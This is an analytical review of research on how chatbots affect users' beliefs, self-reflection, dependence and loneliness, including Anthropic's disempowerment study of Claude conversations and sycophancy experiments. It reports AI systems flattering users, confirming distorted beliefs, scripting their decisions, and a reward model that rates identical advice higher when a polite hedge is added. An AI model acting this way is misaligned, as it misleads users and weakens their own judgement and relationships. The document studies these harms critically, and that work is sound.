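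A real effect would also be easy to miss. If chatbots caused another 5,000 cases a year, the total would rise by about 2%, which researchers probably couldn't detect in national health statistics. They would need to compare people who became ill with similar people who didn't, using records of what each had discussed with a chatbot beforehand. Moore, Anthis and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline conversations with independent researchers. Researchers could use those records to estimate how often users in danger get bad replies, but would still need to find out what happened to those users afterwards.

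## What happens to users' own judgement and reflection

Outside researchers can rarely read enough conversations to learn how often people let a chatbot make judgements for them. Anthropic can access its users' conversations with Claude, and its researchers have published a large analysis of them.

### Disempowerment potential in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on scales of none, mild, moderate or severe.

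The scales measure disempowerment potential, which is a conversation's potential to lead a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Each of the three has its own scale.

| Kind of potential | Rated moderate | Rated severe | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot backs a questionable belief | It confirms a delusion or invents information | Flattering agreement with what the user already thinks |
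| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong | The user hands over moral judgement altogether | Verdicts on people's character |
| Action distortion | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Complete scripts, such as a message ready to send |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. At a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

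The rates were much higher when people discussed their personal lives. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did about 5% of those on health and wellness. In software development, which made up some 40% of all conversations, the rate was below 1%. (The 8% includes moderate cases, so it isn't comparable with the one in 1,300.)

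Claude distorted reality more often by agreeing too warmly with what users already believed than by making things up, which was rare. Those beliefs were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling. In some conversations about romance, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side, and users rarely pushed back. Philippe Jacquet's invented user, who becomes certain that a partner is a narcissist, evidently resembles some real users. In another group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, with emojis and advice to wait three or four hours before sending. Users apparently sent the messages with few changes and came straight back for the next one.

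### From potential to harm

A conversation with disempowerment potential hasn't necessarily harmed anyone. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a visit to a doctor, who controls the prescription and much of what the patient knows about the illness. The visit has considerable disempowerment potential, but a good doctor uses that position as the patient would want. Similarly, someone who asks Claude to write a breakup message may have decided months ago and agree with every word, but a transcript seldom shows the user's values.

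The researchers therefore also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret or action based on a false belief. In 1.5 million conversations, they found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% (roughly 720) and had acted against their own values in 0.018% (roughly 270).

In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent messages drafted or coached by Claude to romantic interests, former partners or relatives, and many regretted it immediately. Claude's summary, which paraphrases users to protect them, includes phrases like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some of the messages had led to rejection or a worse quarrel.

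Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because people who regret a message may never tell Claude. The figures could also be too high, because someone whose message is badly received may later decide that it didn't sound like them, although they meant it when they sent it. The researchers found no case in which a user had clearly adopted a moral judgement that wasn't their own, but it is hard to imagine what a user could type that would reveal this.

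They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any kind got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. This held across subjects, so subject matter alone doesn't explain it. Users who had adopted a false belief also gave above-average ratings, while those who had acted against their values gave much lower ones, presumably because many of them had noticed. A developer who relies on such ratings will therefore learn about harms that users recognise, but may reward responses that cause harms users don't notice.

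Disempowerment potential became more common in these rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but Sharma and colleagues can't say whether the models changed, the users changed, or people had become more willing to confide.

All these rates are best treated as rough, because Claude was rating conversations with Claude and the check on its ratings was lenient. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but a rater who called every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The check therefore provides little assurance that Claude distinguished mild from moderate correctly, and the 8% depends on that distinction.

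The definition also excludes some of what critics of over-delegation worry about. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill isn't always disempowering. People who use GPS may no longer be able to navigate by the stars, but they still get where they want to go. On this view, the loss matters only if people need the skill to see the world accurately, sense what they value or act on it. That seems right about navigation, but it suggests that emotional skills are different. A woman who can't tell whether she is angry or ashamed without asking Claude has lost something she needs to know what matters to her. Her transcript might still look healthy, because the study rates what happens in a conversation, not what the user could have done without it. The study is therefore much better evidence on whether people trust chatbots too much than on whether they fall out of practice.

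### Being told that you are right

The conversation logs can't show what users would have thought if Claude had been less agreeable. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with experiments on interpersonal conflict, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

The researchers first measured how much chatbots agree with people. Across 11 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, the models endorsed what a user had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. This suggests that the models are unusually forgiving, although Reddit's voters aren't an ideal moral authority and had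 also heard only one side.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a single AI-written reply, which either endorsed their behaviour or sided with the voters. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to be about as sycophantic as commercial products or not to be sycophantic. Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, take the initiative to improve the situation or change their behaviour.

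| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right, sycophantic against non-sycophantic (7-point scale) | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | 2.07 points higher | 1.34 points lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.55 higher | 1.04 lower |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | 1.03 higher | 0.49 lower |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, as one would expect when people already know a lot about the quarrel, but one short conversation still changed people's certainty by one point on a seven-point scale and cut their willingness to repair the relationship by about 10%. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rated its replies higher and were more inclined to use it again.

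Neither the style of the reply nor the label measurably changed these judgements. Earlier experiments found that people feel less heard when they know a message comes from AI, but knowing this doesn't seem to protect their judgement. The effect on judgement was stronger among people who considered the adviser objective, which fits Osler's suggestion that users defer to chatbots partly because they expect a machine to be impartial.

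The preprint of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), offers a possible explanation. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. The woman who asks a chatbot about her quarrel with her sister might be told nothing false and still spend ten minutes thinking only about herself.

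The experiments compared a flattering chatbot with a candid one, but had no group that went without a chatbot. The difference could therefore arise because flattery makes people surer of themselves, because candour makes them less sure, or both. Either way, a developer's choice between the two affects what users conclude about their own behaviour.

The change may not always be for the worse. In the imagined conflicts, voters had decided that the participant was wrong, but nobody had judged the real ones, and some of those 800 people were presumably in the right. A man who apologises to a bullying brother after every argument might benefit from hearing that he did nothing wrong. But a sycophantic chatbot would tell the brother the same thing. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions immediately after the conversation, and some participants may have apologised the next morning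 anyway.

### Offloading and surrender

The same reply from a chatbot can affect two users differently, depending on what they do with it. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) distinguishes cognitive offloading from cognitive surrender. People offload when they give a tool part of a task and keep reasoning about the whole, as when an accountant uses a calculator. They surrender when they adopt the tool's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny.

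Shaw and Nave tested this in three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked on seven such puzzles alone, while 238 could consult a version of GPT-4o as much as they liked. The researchers had programmed it, without telling participants, to give the right answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, on the others.

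| | Share of puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People who could use it were more confident in their answers than people who couldn't (77% against 65%), even though it was wrong about half the time, and their confidence didn't fall significantly when it gave them more wrong answers. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. This changed people's overall performance, but faulty answers still misled them.

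The 80% figure somewhat overstates how much people surrendered their judgement. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to reach by themselves, so some of those who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure, and it is substantial, especially since participants ignored the chatbot on nearly half of the puzzles.

But the table also contains an argument for surrendering. With a chatbot that is right half the time, people would on average solve about 51% of the puzzles, which is still better than 45.8%. If people treated a more or less reliable chatbot in the same way, the break-even point can be found by setting

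71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) = 45.8

where p is the share of puzzles the chatbot gets right. This gives p ≈ 0.36. A chatbot that was right more than 36% of the time would therefore improve the average answer, and current models solve puzzles like these far more reliably than that. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender isn't necessarily irrational, and that deferring to a better system can be the best thing to do.

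A pragmatist in Colby's tradition could apply the same reasoning to personal advice, but nobody knows p for that kind of advice. Researchers can check the answers to the puzzles, but nobody can check whether someone should forgive their father, which depends partly on what that person values. High confidence is also harder to correct, because nobody marks the decision wrong afterwards. The experiments show that people readily adopt a fluent answer even when they could have worked out a better one. They don't show that people do this as readily with decisions about their marriages, where they know more than the chatbot and have more to lose.

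The distinction also limits what researchers can learn from transcripts, since a user who replies "perfect" to a draft apology may have done either.

### What people notice in themselves

In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked users directly about AI-assisted cognitive reframing. In cognitive reframing, a person learns to replace a harsh thought, such as "I'm a complete failure", with a more balanced one. Patients in therapy practise this themselves. In this study, 28 people wrote about a recent stressful experience, and GPT-4o rewrote the whole account in the first person, as though the writer had already reached a healthier view of it.

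On the whole, the rewriting made people feel better. Emotions became less intense for 75% of participants, and negative feelings fell by an average of 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Positive feelings hardly changed. But 79% felt less ownership of the rewritten text than of their own, with an average fall of 1.9 points out of five, and 68% felt it was less true to who they currently were. Just over half, though, felt it was closer to who they wanted to be.

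People predictably feel less ownership of something they didn't write. Their objections to particular sentences are more informative. One participant objected to a line about committing to embrace their unique identity, because committing is hard and they didn't feel able to say it aloud. This is close to what Moran means by a state of mind that a person can't avow. Another complained that the AI had given the story a happy ending and smoothed over "all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". A third, who had written about a visa problem that kept him from visiting his family, called the suggestion that he could find ways to stay connected "empty talk".

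Others used the rewriting to think further. One participant realised that even her own experience could be seen from another angle, and began to treat it as a chance to handle things better. The first-person wording made some suggestions easier to accept because, as another participant put it, they seemed to be "really coming from me". This helps therapeutically if the suggestion is good, but it could also make a bad one harder to notice.

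Participants in this study could highlight, delete and edit the text, and an interviewer asked them to explain each change. This probably made them more critical than someone using an app alone. Nearly all were graduate students, none reported a current diagnosis or treatment for a mental health condition, and the study had no comparison group of people who reframed their own thoughts. Each session lasted about an hour, so the study couldn't show whether reading a reframed story helps people do the reframing themselves next time.

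In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter (74) agreed that they felt dependent on chatbots, and these people typically used them several times a day.

Many participants described handing over decisions, from where to eat to choices about work and health. One felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making a decision, and to feel better when anxious. Others used chatbots to find out what they were feeling or to break down their thoughts about a relationship. Several thought their abilities had weakened as a result. One said they felt almost helpless without a chatbot, although they knew they could learn new things without it. Participants who described somebody else's habits were harsher. One was worried about a parent who had asked a chatbot to plan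 their children's day, including when to get up and go to bed.

These accounts closely match what critics of over-delegation predict, but they can't confirm that anyone has lost a skill, because people who feel inadequate may both turn to chatbots more and judge their own abilities more harshly. The emotional examples also came from a minority. Even among participants who felt dependent, the typical answer to a question about using chatbots to manage feelings was "somewhat disagree", and much of what they reported concerned schoolwork and coding. Still, these people were worried, and users who notice that they are delegating more than they would like might welcome a chatbot that encourages them to do more themselves.

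### Can a chatbot hand the work back?

One approach is to have the chatbot ask questions and leave the interpreting to the user, as in MindfulDiary, a journaling app for psychiatric patients. Its language model asks about the patient's day and follows up on the answers, within rules that the developers drew up with clinicians. The patient's psychiatrist can read the resulting record. In a four-week test published in 2024, 28 patients with major depression and five psychiatrists used the app. It helped patients keep fuller records of their days and helped the psychiatrists empathise with them. But the test had no comparison group and didn't measure whether patients became better at reflecting without the app.

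DiaryMate, from some of the same researchers, does more of the user's work by suggesting sentences for the diary. Over ten days, 24 people used the suggestions to look at their experiences from several angles, but they also tended to rely too much on the suggestions and often preferred the model's description of an emotion to their own. The contrast suggests that it matters whether a tool offers questions or sentences, although two small studies of different people aren't enough to establish this.

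In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) asked 17 young adults in the United States, most with moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression, to design chatbots for difficult situations. In one situation, the chatbot would teach coping skills so that its user needed it less over time. Other participants wanted help preparing for a conversation with a real person. One had told a chatbot how someone usually reacted to important discussions, then asked for wording that wouldn't provoke that person and a way to withdraw if necessary. The chatbot supplies some of the wording, but the user still has the conversation. Because the researchers wrote the goal of needing the chatbot less into the scenario, the study can't show that people would choose such a product over one that simply comforts them.

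Schools provide better evidence that withholding answers can preserve learning. *PAUSE* (Alam, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with access to GPT-4 solved more maths problems than their classmates, but did worse once the researchers took it away. Another group used a version that withheld answers and gave hints prepared with teachers' help, which largely avoided the loss. Maths isn't much like a quarrel, but the result shows that the same underlying model may affect people's later abilities differently depending on how it behaves.

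AI companies have adopted something like this as policy. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that when a user asks a question such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help them think the decision through, by asking questions and weighing the pros and cons, rather than give a straight answer. This is sensible when a couple have drifted apart, but someone who has just described being strangled needs to be told clearly that they are in danger. A chatbot can also make the decision for a user without appearing to, for example by listing six reasons to leave and two to stay.

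*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. It includes a more general test, under which reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who wants a working program but doesn't want to learn to code can leave the coding to Claude, while a student who wants to learn should get a different kind of help. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude is meant to provide it and also help the person find other sources of support.

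This test allows for people wanting different things from a chatbot, so the man who finds self-examination tedious could pass it. But it depends on the ability to reflect, which is the ability in question. A person who has stopped reflecting may endorse their reliance for that very reason, and in Sharma's study most of the users who had adopted false beliefs showed continued belief rather than regret. Claude also can't observe what somebody would endorse on reflection. It can ask, or guess from the conversation, and a thumbs-up is a poor substitute. It would be better to ask people some weeks later whether they were glad to have left a decision to Claude.

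There is little public evidence that current models follow these policies. In 2025, Sturgeon and colleagues released HumanAgencyBench, a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether a model leaves important decisions to the user and encourages learning. They found low to moderate support for users' agency overall, with large differences between companies. Claude models scored highest on average but lowest on avoiding the manipulation of users' values. The models tested are now old, and the requests were simulated.

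Anthropic also evaluates Claude for sycophancy, which is worth measuring, but a candid chatbot can still make decisions for users. It can bluntly tell a woman that she was wrong and should apologise, and then tell her exactly what to write.

Sharma and colleagues tested more directly whether training would encourage Claude to leave decisions to users. They wrote 360 artificial prompts in which users invited Claude to take over, for example by asking what to do, and collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then picked the highest-scoring replies using a reward model, the kind of model that scores replies during training. This didn't substantially change the share of replies that took over the user's judgement, so training on such scores wouldn't by itself make Claude more or less inclined to decide for people.

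In the test, the model that graded the replies also sometimes scored identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". A company that trained a chatbot to satisfy that grader might get one that decides just as much for users but words it more politely. The conversations in the main study took place a month before Anthropic published the constitution, so they can't show whether it made a difference.

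### A trial that takes the chatbot away

No long trial seems to have measured people's reflection or emotional skill after they stopped using a chatbot. Shoshani's trial of Kai followed students for three months after the programme, but it measured their symptoms. Education researchers have shown that such tests are feasible. Besides the maths experiment, Alam cites another group's randomised trials with 1,222 people, in which AI assistance made people less persistent and worsened their performance when they later worked without it.

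A trial could test how chatbots affect reflection by recruiting adults who already take personal problems to a general-purpose chatbot and randomly assigning them to one of three groups for six months. One group would use an ordinary chatbot that interprets, advises and drafts messages on request. Another would use the same model with instructions to ask for the user's own view first, offer more than one interpretation, and help a little less each month. The third would keep a written journal without AI. All three groups would then stop these activities for three months. People with OCD would need a separate trial, since many of them need to practise leaving questions unanswered.

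The researchers would test participants at the start, at the end of the six months and again after the three months without the chatbot, always in a room with no phone. Each time, participants would spend twenty minutes writing about a recent conflict of their own. Raters who didn't know which group anyone belonged to would score whether the writer named specific feelings, considered the other person's side, thought of more than one explanation, and reached a decision with reasons. To test emotional skill, the researchers could ask participants to recall something upsetting and then try to calm down by any method they knew, while reporting their distress every minute. A depression questionnaire would measure relief separately, so that the researchers could see whether relief and skill changed together.

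Self-assessment wouldn't be enough, because someone who has stopped noticing their feelings may not realize they have stopped. Alam's PAUSE, a free online questionnaire, helps people notice how much thinking they leave to AI, but Alam presents no evidence that it measures this reliably.

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

where d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The other numbers give an 80% chance of finding an effect of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For a fairly small effect of d = 0.25, this comes to about 250 people. If 30% dropped out, each group would need to start with about 360, or nearly 1,100 in all, which is close to the size of Shoshani's trial.

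If chatbots deprive people of practice at reflecting, users of the ordinary chatbot might feel best during the six months but write less thoughtfully than the journal group after losing access to it. The group whose chatbot held back should also do better than the ordinary chatbot's users. If all three groups were equally good at reflecting afterwards, the worry about lost practice would look exaggerated, at least for adults over half a year. The results might be different for teenagers, who are still learning these skills.

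The hardest part would be the three months without AI. Researchers can't remove ChatGPT from people's phones, so they would have to pay participants to stay away from it, ask for usage records and accept that some would cheat. They should keep everyone in their originally assigned group when comparing results, since excluding the cheaters would leave out the people who found it hardest to stop. Participants who had come to depend on the chatbot would also need a clinician they could call.

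Researchers could learn more by asking the other people in these conflicts how things turned out, if participants agreed. A sister or colleague could report whether anyone had apologised and whether the apology seemed sincere.

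## Dependence, and the effect on human relationships

AI support can lead people towards others or away from them. A man might work out with a chatbot what he wants to say to his brother and then phone him, or he might tell the chatbot, feel better and never phone. Researchers could ask the friends and relatives of someone who uses a chatbot whether that person still confides in them, as well as whether an apology seemed sincere.

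Asking people whether they feel lonely doesn't show how much they socialise or whether they depend on a chatbot. People can feel lonely at a crowded party, or live alone without feeling lonely, so researchers measure loneliness and social contact separately. Dependence is separate too, since someone can be very attached to a chatbot and still see friends every day.

### Reliance and harm in donated conversations

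In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that users of Character.AI and Replika had donated for research. They define emotional overreliance as reliance on AI for emotional support that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. Because compulsion isn't visible in a transcript, they drew on 44 earlier papers to list 14 behaviours that are, such as asking the AI whether a reaction was justified or saying there is no need to talk to other people. Three to five annotators read each conversation, and a behaviour counted if most of them agreed it was present.

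At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 of 114 conversations (63.2%) from 110 adults. The most common was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which annotators found in 58 conversations. One user, for example, asked a chatbot about its "life as a spy". Users shared their private lives in 35 conversations. Behaviours closer to the definition were rarer. Annotators found emotional dependence in 16 conversations, deference to the AI on emotional judgements in 13, statements that the user didn't need to talk to others in five, and compulsive return in one. Five conversations contained 61% of all the messages that showed any of the behaviours.

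The researchers also looked for relational harm, meaning bad consequences that arise within or through the relationship with the AI, and found it in 12 conversations (10.5%). They didn't include conversations in which a user only described an unhappy life. In one conversation they included, a man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and Replika replied by asking his name, which made him feel worse. Most of the harm was either dependence itself or anger, distress and other bad feelings. Annotators recorded one instance of displacement and one of divorce.

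Nguyen and colleagues separate reliance from harm because reliance describes how a person uses the AI, while harm describes what happens as a result. An isolated woman could talk to a chatbot every night and be better off for it, while a man could have an upsetting argument with a chatbot he had just started using. If researchers treated every strong attachment as harmful, they couldn't find out whether attachment leads to harm. The separation is incomplete, though, because "dependency" is also on their list of 35 harms. We would therefore expect it to appear often alongside emotional dependence, as it did.

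The sample can't show how common either is among users in general. Everyone in it used a companion app, spoke English and had agreed to donate private conversations. Only 167 of the 303 people in the original survey agreed to do so. Among the 63 users whose files had usable dates, half had chat histories covering no more than a couple of hours, which is too little time to see a habit form. Someone who has stopped calling friends may also never mention it to the chatbot. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT users seem unusually attached in a given week is far lower, but it uses a stricter test on a much broader group.

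### Loneliness over a few weeks

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a version of ChatGPT that used text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each person to talk about anything they liked, a set personal topic such as gratitude, or a set impersonal topic such as how history shaped modern technology.

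Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the study lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. But the researchers did not assign how long people talked, so heavier use may not have caused these differences. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might feel lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, so the study provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

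The randomised comparisons produced small differences. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than those who could discuss anything. People who used either voice mode were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. However, the researchers adjusted these results for time spent talking, which the assignments themselves affected, and this kind of adjustment can reintroduce some of the bias that randomisation prevents.

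Across the whole study, loneliness and socialising both fell a little. Because every participant had a chatbot, Fang and colleagues can't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, caused either change.

Trials with other kinds of comparison suggest that the relief is real but may not last. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that people felt less lonely after a session with a chatbot than before it. But over the week, loneliness also declined in the control group, perhaps because the researchers' daily check-ins felt caring. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an experiment in which people either chatted with Replika or played word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial of this design with 183 people, in which the companion had no overall effect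 on loneliness or human relationships and was less habit-forming than the word games.

Texting another person may ease loneliness more than chatting with an AI or keeping a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some chatted with a supportive AI "friend", and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. New students may benefit more than most people from meeting one another, since a stranger on the same course could become a friend.

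### Growing attached without feeling better

People can also become attached to a chatbot without gaining much from it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of one model, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to eager for a relationship, by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity.

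People with the warmer versions felt about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than people with the colder versions, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional health and connections with other people were no better or worse. Participants assigned to discuss personal matters ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics.

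People became most attached to moderately warm versions, while the warmest put some people off. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models and found that typical ones from 2025 were already fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment. This is a little worrying because a company that wants people to come back has no reason to make its chatbot colder.

By the end of the study, 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more but liked it less than they had at the start, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person developed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one. But only the direction of change counted, so even a slight shift could put someone in this group. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The researchers suggest that heavy use may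 crowd out healthier activities. That is plausible, but the warmer versions did not measurably weaken people's human connections within the month.

### Studies that last a year

A four-week study may be too short to show friendships fading. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt less connected to others later turned to chatbots more for company. Increased use, in turn, predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but did not significantly predict a loss of connection on a broader and more stable measure. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn says the possibility that chatbots might worsen loneliness is more surprising and important than the fact that lonely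 people use them. In the paper, Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analyses were exploratory.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the time of the second survey spent less time with other people in person and reported lower wellbeing. To estimate how much of the link with wellbeing runs through in-person contact, the researchers multiplied two associations. People who scored one standard deviation higher on intensity scored 0.17 lower on in-person contact, and each standard deviation of contact went with about 0.14 more wellbeing. The result is

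−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

standard deviations of wellbeing, which is tiny. The rest of the association was larger, at −0.06, but not statistically significant. It is therefore a stretch to conclude, as Zhang and colleagues do, that lower in-person contact mainly explains the link.

The study also measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so it can't show which change came first. For example, a user who had just moved to a new city would see fewer people, feel worse and have more time for Character.AI. Not everyone became dependent, either. A quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using Character.AI.

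### A bridge or a substitute

In a crisis, someone who turns to a chatbot may have no one else to talk to. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, surveyed 53 American adults who had used AI during a mental health crisis and interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. About a third of the users said they had no access to a professional or friend at the time. A third feared that people would judge them, and about a quarter didn't want to burden anyone.

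Ajmani and colleagues distinguish between AI that serves as a bridge to human support, by helping people get ready to reach out, and AI that becomes a substitute and prevents human connection. Many chatbots respond to a crisis by giving a helpline number, but none of the 53 users in their study reported contacting one afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending it. The repeated advice frustrated one user, who went to sleep. The researchers think a chatbot should help the person choose somebody to contact and work out what to say, though they acknowledge that this slower approach may not suit someone in immediate danger.

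Afterwards, 60% of the users took what the researchers call a positive action. One had used AI as a "life-saving bridge" through the night and called a regular therapist in the morning. But 22% used a coping technique by themselves, such as a breathing exercise. Only 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, so fewer than four in ten clearly turned to another person. Without a comparison group, we can't know how many would have done so without AI. The survey also could not include anyone who had died, and people whom a chatbot had failed badly may have been less likely to answer it.

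A chatbot can help someone through a night until they can reach other people, but over a year it can take those people's place. One respondent regularly used AI for encouragement to get out of bed and brush their teeth, and found this embarrassing to admit. One conversation would not be enough to tell whether the help kept that person functioning well enough to see other people or made being without them easier to bear.

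### People with no one, and people who rehearse

When people have no one they can talk to about a problem, using AI for support doesn't replace a human conversation. One user in the crisis survey had no support besides a boyfriend, and the crisis was about him. Another was distressed about being LGBTQ+, had not come out to family or friends, and lived in what they called a homophobic area. Telling either of them to talk to someone they trust would not have helped much.

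Having few people to turn to may also make AI support riskier. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions have lower wellbeing. They may already have been unhappier, but they also have fewer people to notice if the companion makes things worse. People can also be alone despite having friends. Many respondents to the crisis survey said that friends and family were available, yet rated themselves more likely to turn to AI.

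*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions and found that some people used chatbots to rehearse difficult conversations. Some used AI alongside friends, therapists or religious communities, and others used it in their place. Rehearsal is the clearest example of AI use that supports human relationships, provided that the real conversation takes place. A woman who practises telling her mother about her depression may find the courage to do it, or she may feel so relieved after practising that she puts it off.

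A successful rehearsal can also end a relationship. One user in the crisis survey discussed a distressing friendship with ChatGPT, decided to end the friendship and got help with the message. This would count as a loss if we only counted friendships, though it may have been a good decision.

### Friends, partners and shared values

AI support might change how people live together. Amitabha Palmer, an ethicist whom Kusterbeck interviewed about therapy chatbots, argues that a tool can benefit each user but still displace activities that sustain shared values.

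Suppose everyone in a group of friends starts taking break-ups and family quarrels to a chatbot. Each gets decent advice immediately, but they miss what they would have learned by talking to each other. When friends argue about whether it was cruel to end a relationship by text, they are also working out together what they consider cruel. They learn who will come round in a crisis, and those who come round learn how to comfort somebody. If the others have lost the habit of confiding, one member can't easily restore it alone.

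Zhang and colleagues make a related argument about attention, that when a user turns from a friend to an AI companion, the friend also loses company and support. Neither argument is supported by measurements of these losses, and most trials would miss them because they follow only the users. The break-even share for substitution calculated earlier also leaves them out.

The argument depends on which values people share. Someone living in a homophobic area, for example, might be better off if the neighbours had less influence. People have also kept their friendships while confiding in priests and therapists, though most didn't consult a priest or therapist about every quarrel.

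Partners can feel the effect more directly. One therapist has described a partner who brought a chatbot's verdict to couples therapy, where therapists generally avoid ruling on who is right. The other partner then has to argue against advice from outside the session, and may reasonably feel outnumbered. A therapist could still use the verdict by asking what the person typed to get it, since people may tell a chatbot about a resentment they have never mentioned at home.

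### Counting the conversations that AI replaces

To decide between these pictures, researchers need to know what happens to the conversations people would otherwise have had. Asking users can help, but people are poor judges of what they would have done. A better study would recruit adults who don't yet use AI for emotional support, randomly offer it to half, and have everyone keep a brief diary for six months. Whenever something upset them, they would record whether they told a person, a chatbot, both or nobody.

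For example, suppose that people without a chatbot tell somebody about six of every ten upsetting events. People with one tell a person about five and the chatbot about four. They have lost one human conversation for every four with the chatbot, a substitution rate of 25%. If they instead told a person about seven, the chatbot would on balance be a bridge. (These numbers are invented.)

Researchers should plan before the trial to report separately on people who start with someone to confide in and people who don't. People with no one to confide in have few conversations to lose, so the more useful result for them would be whether they have found someone to talk to by the end. The diary should also record how much each conversation mattered, because telling a colleague about a bad day may not make up for no longer telling a husband about a miscarriage.

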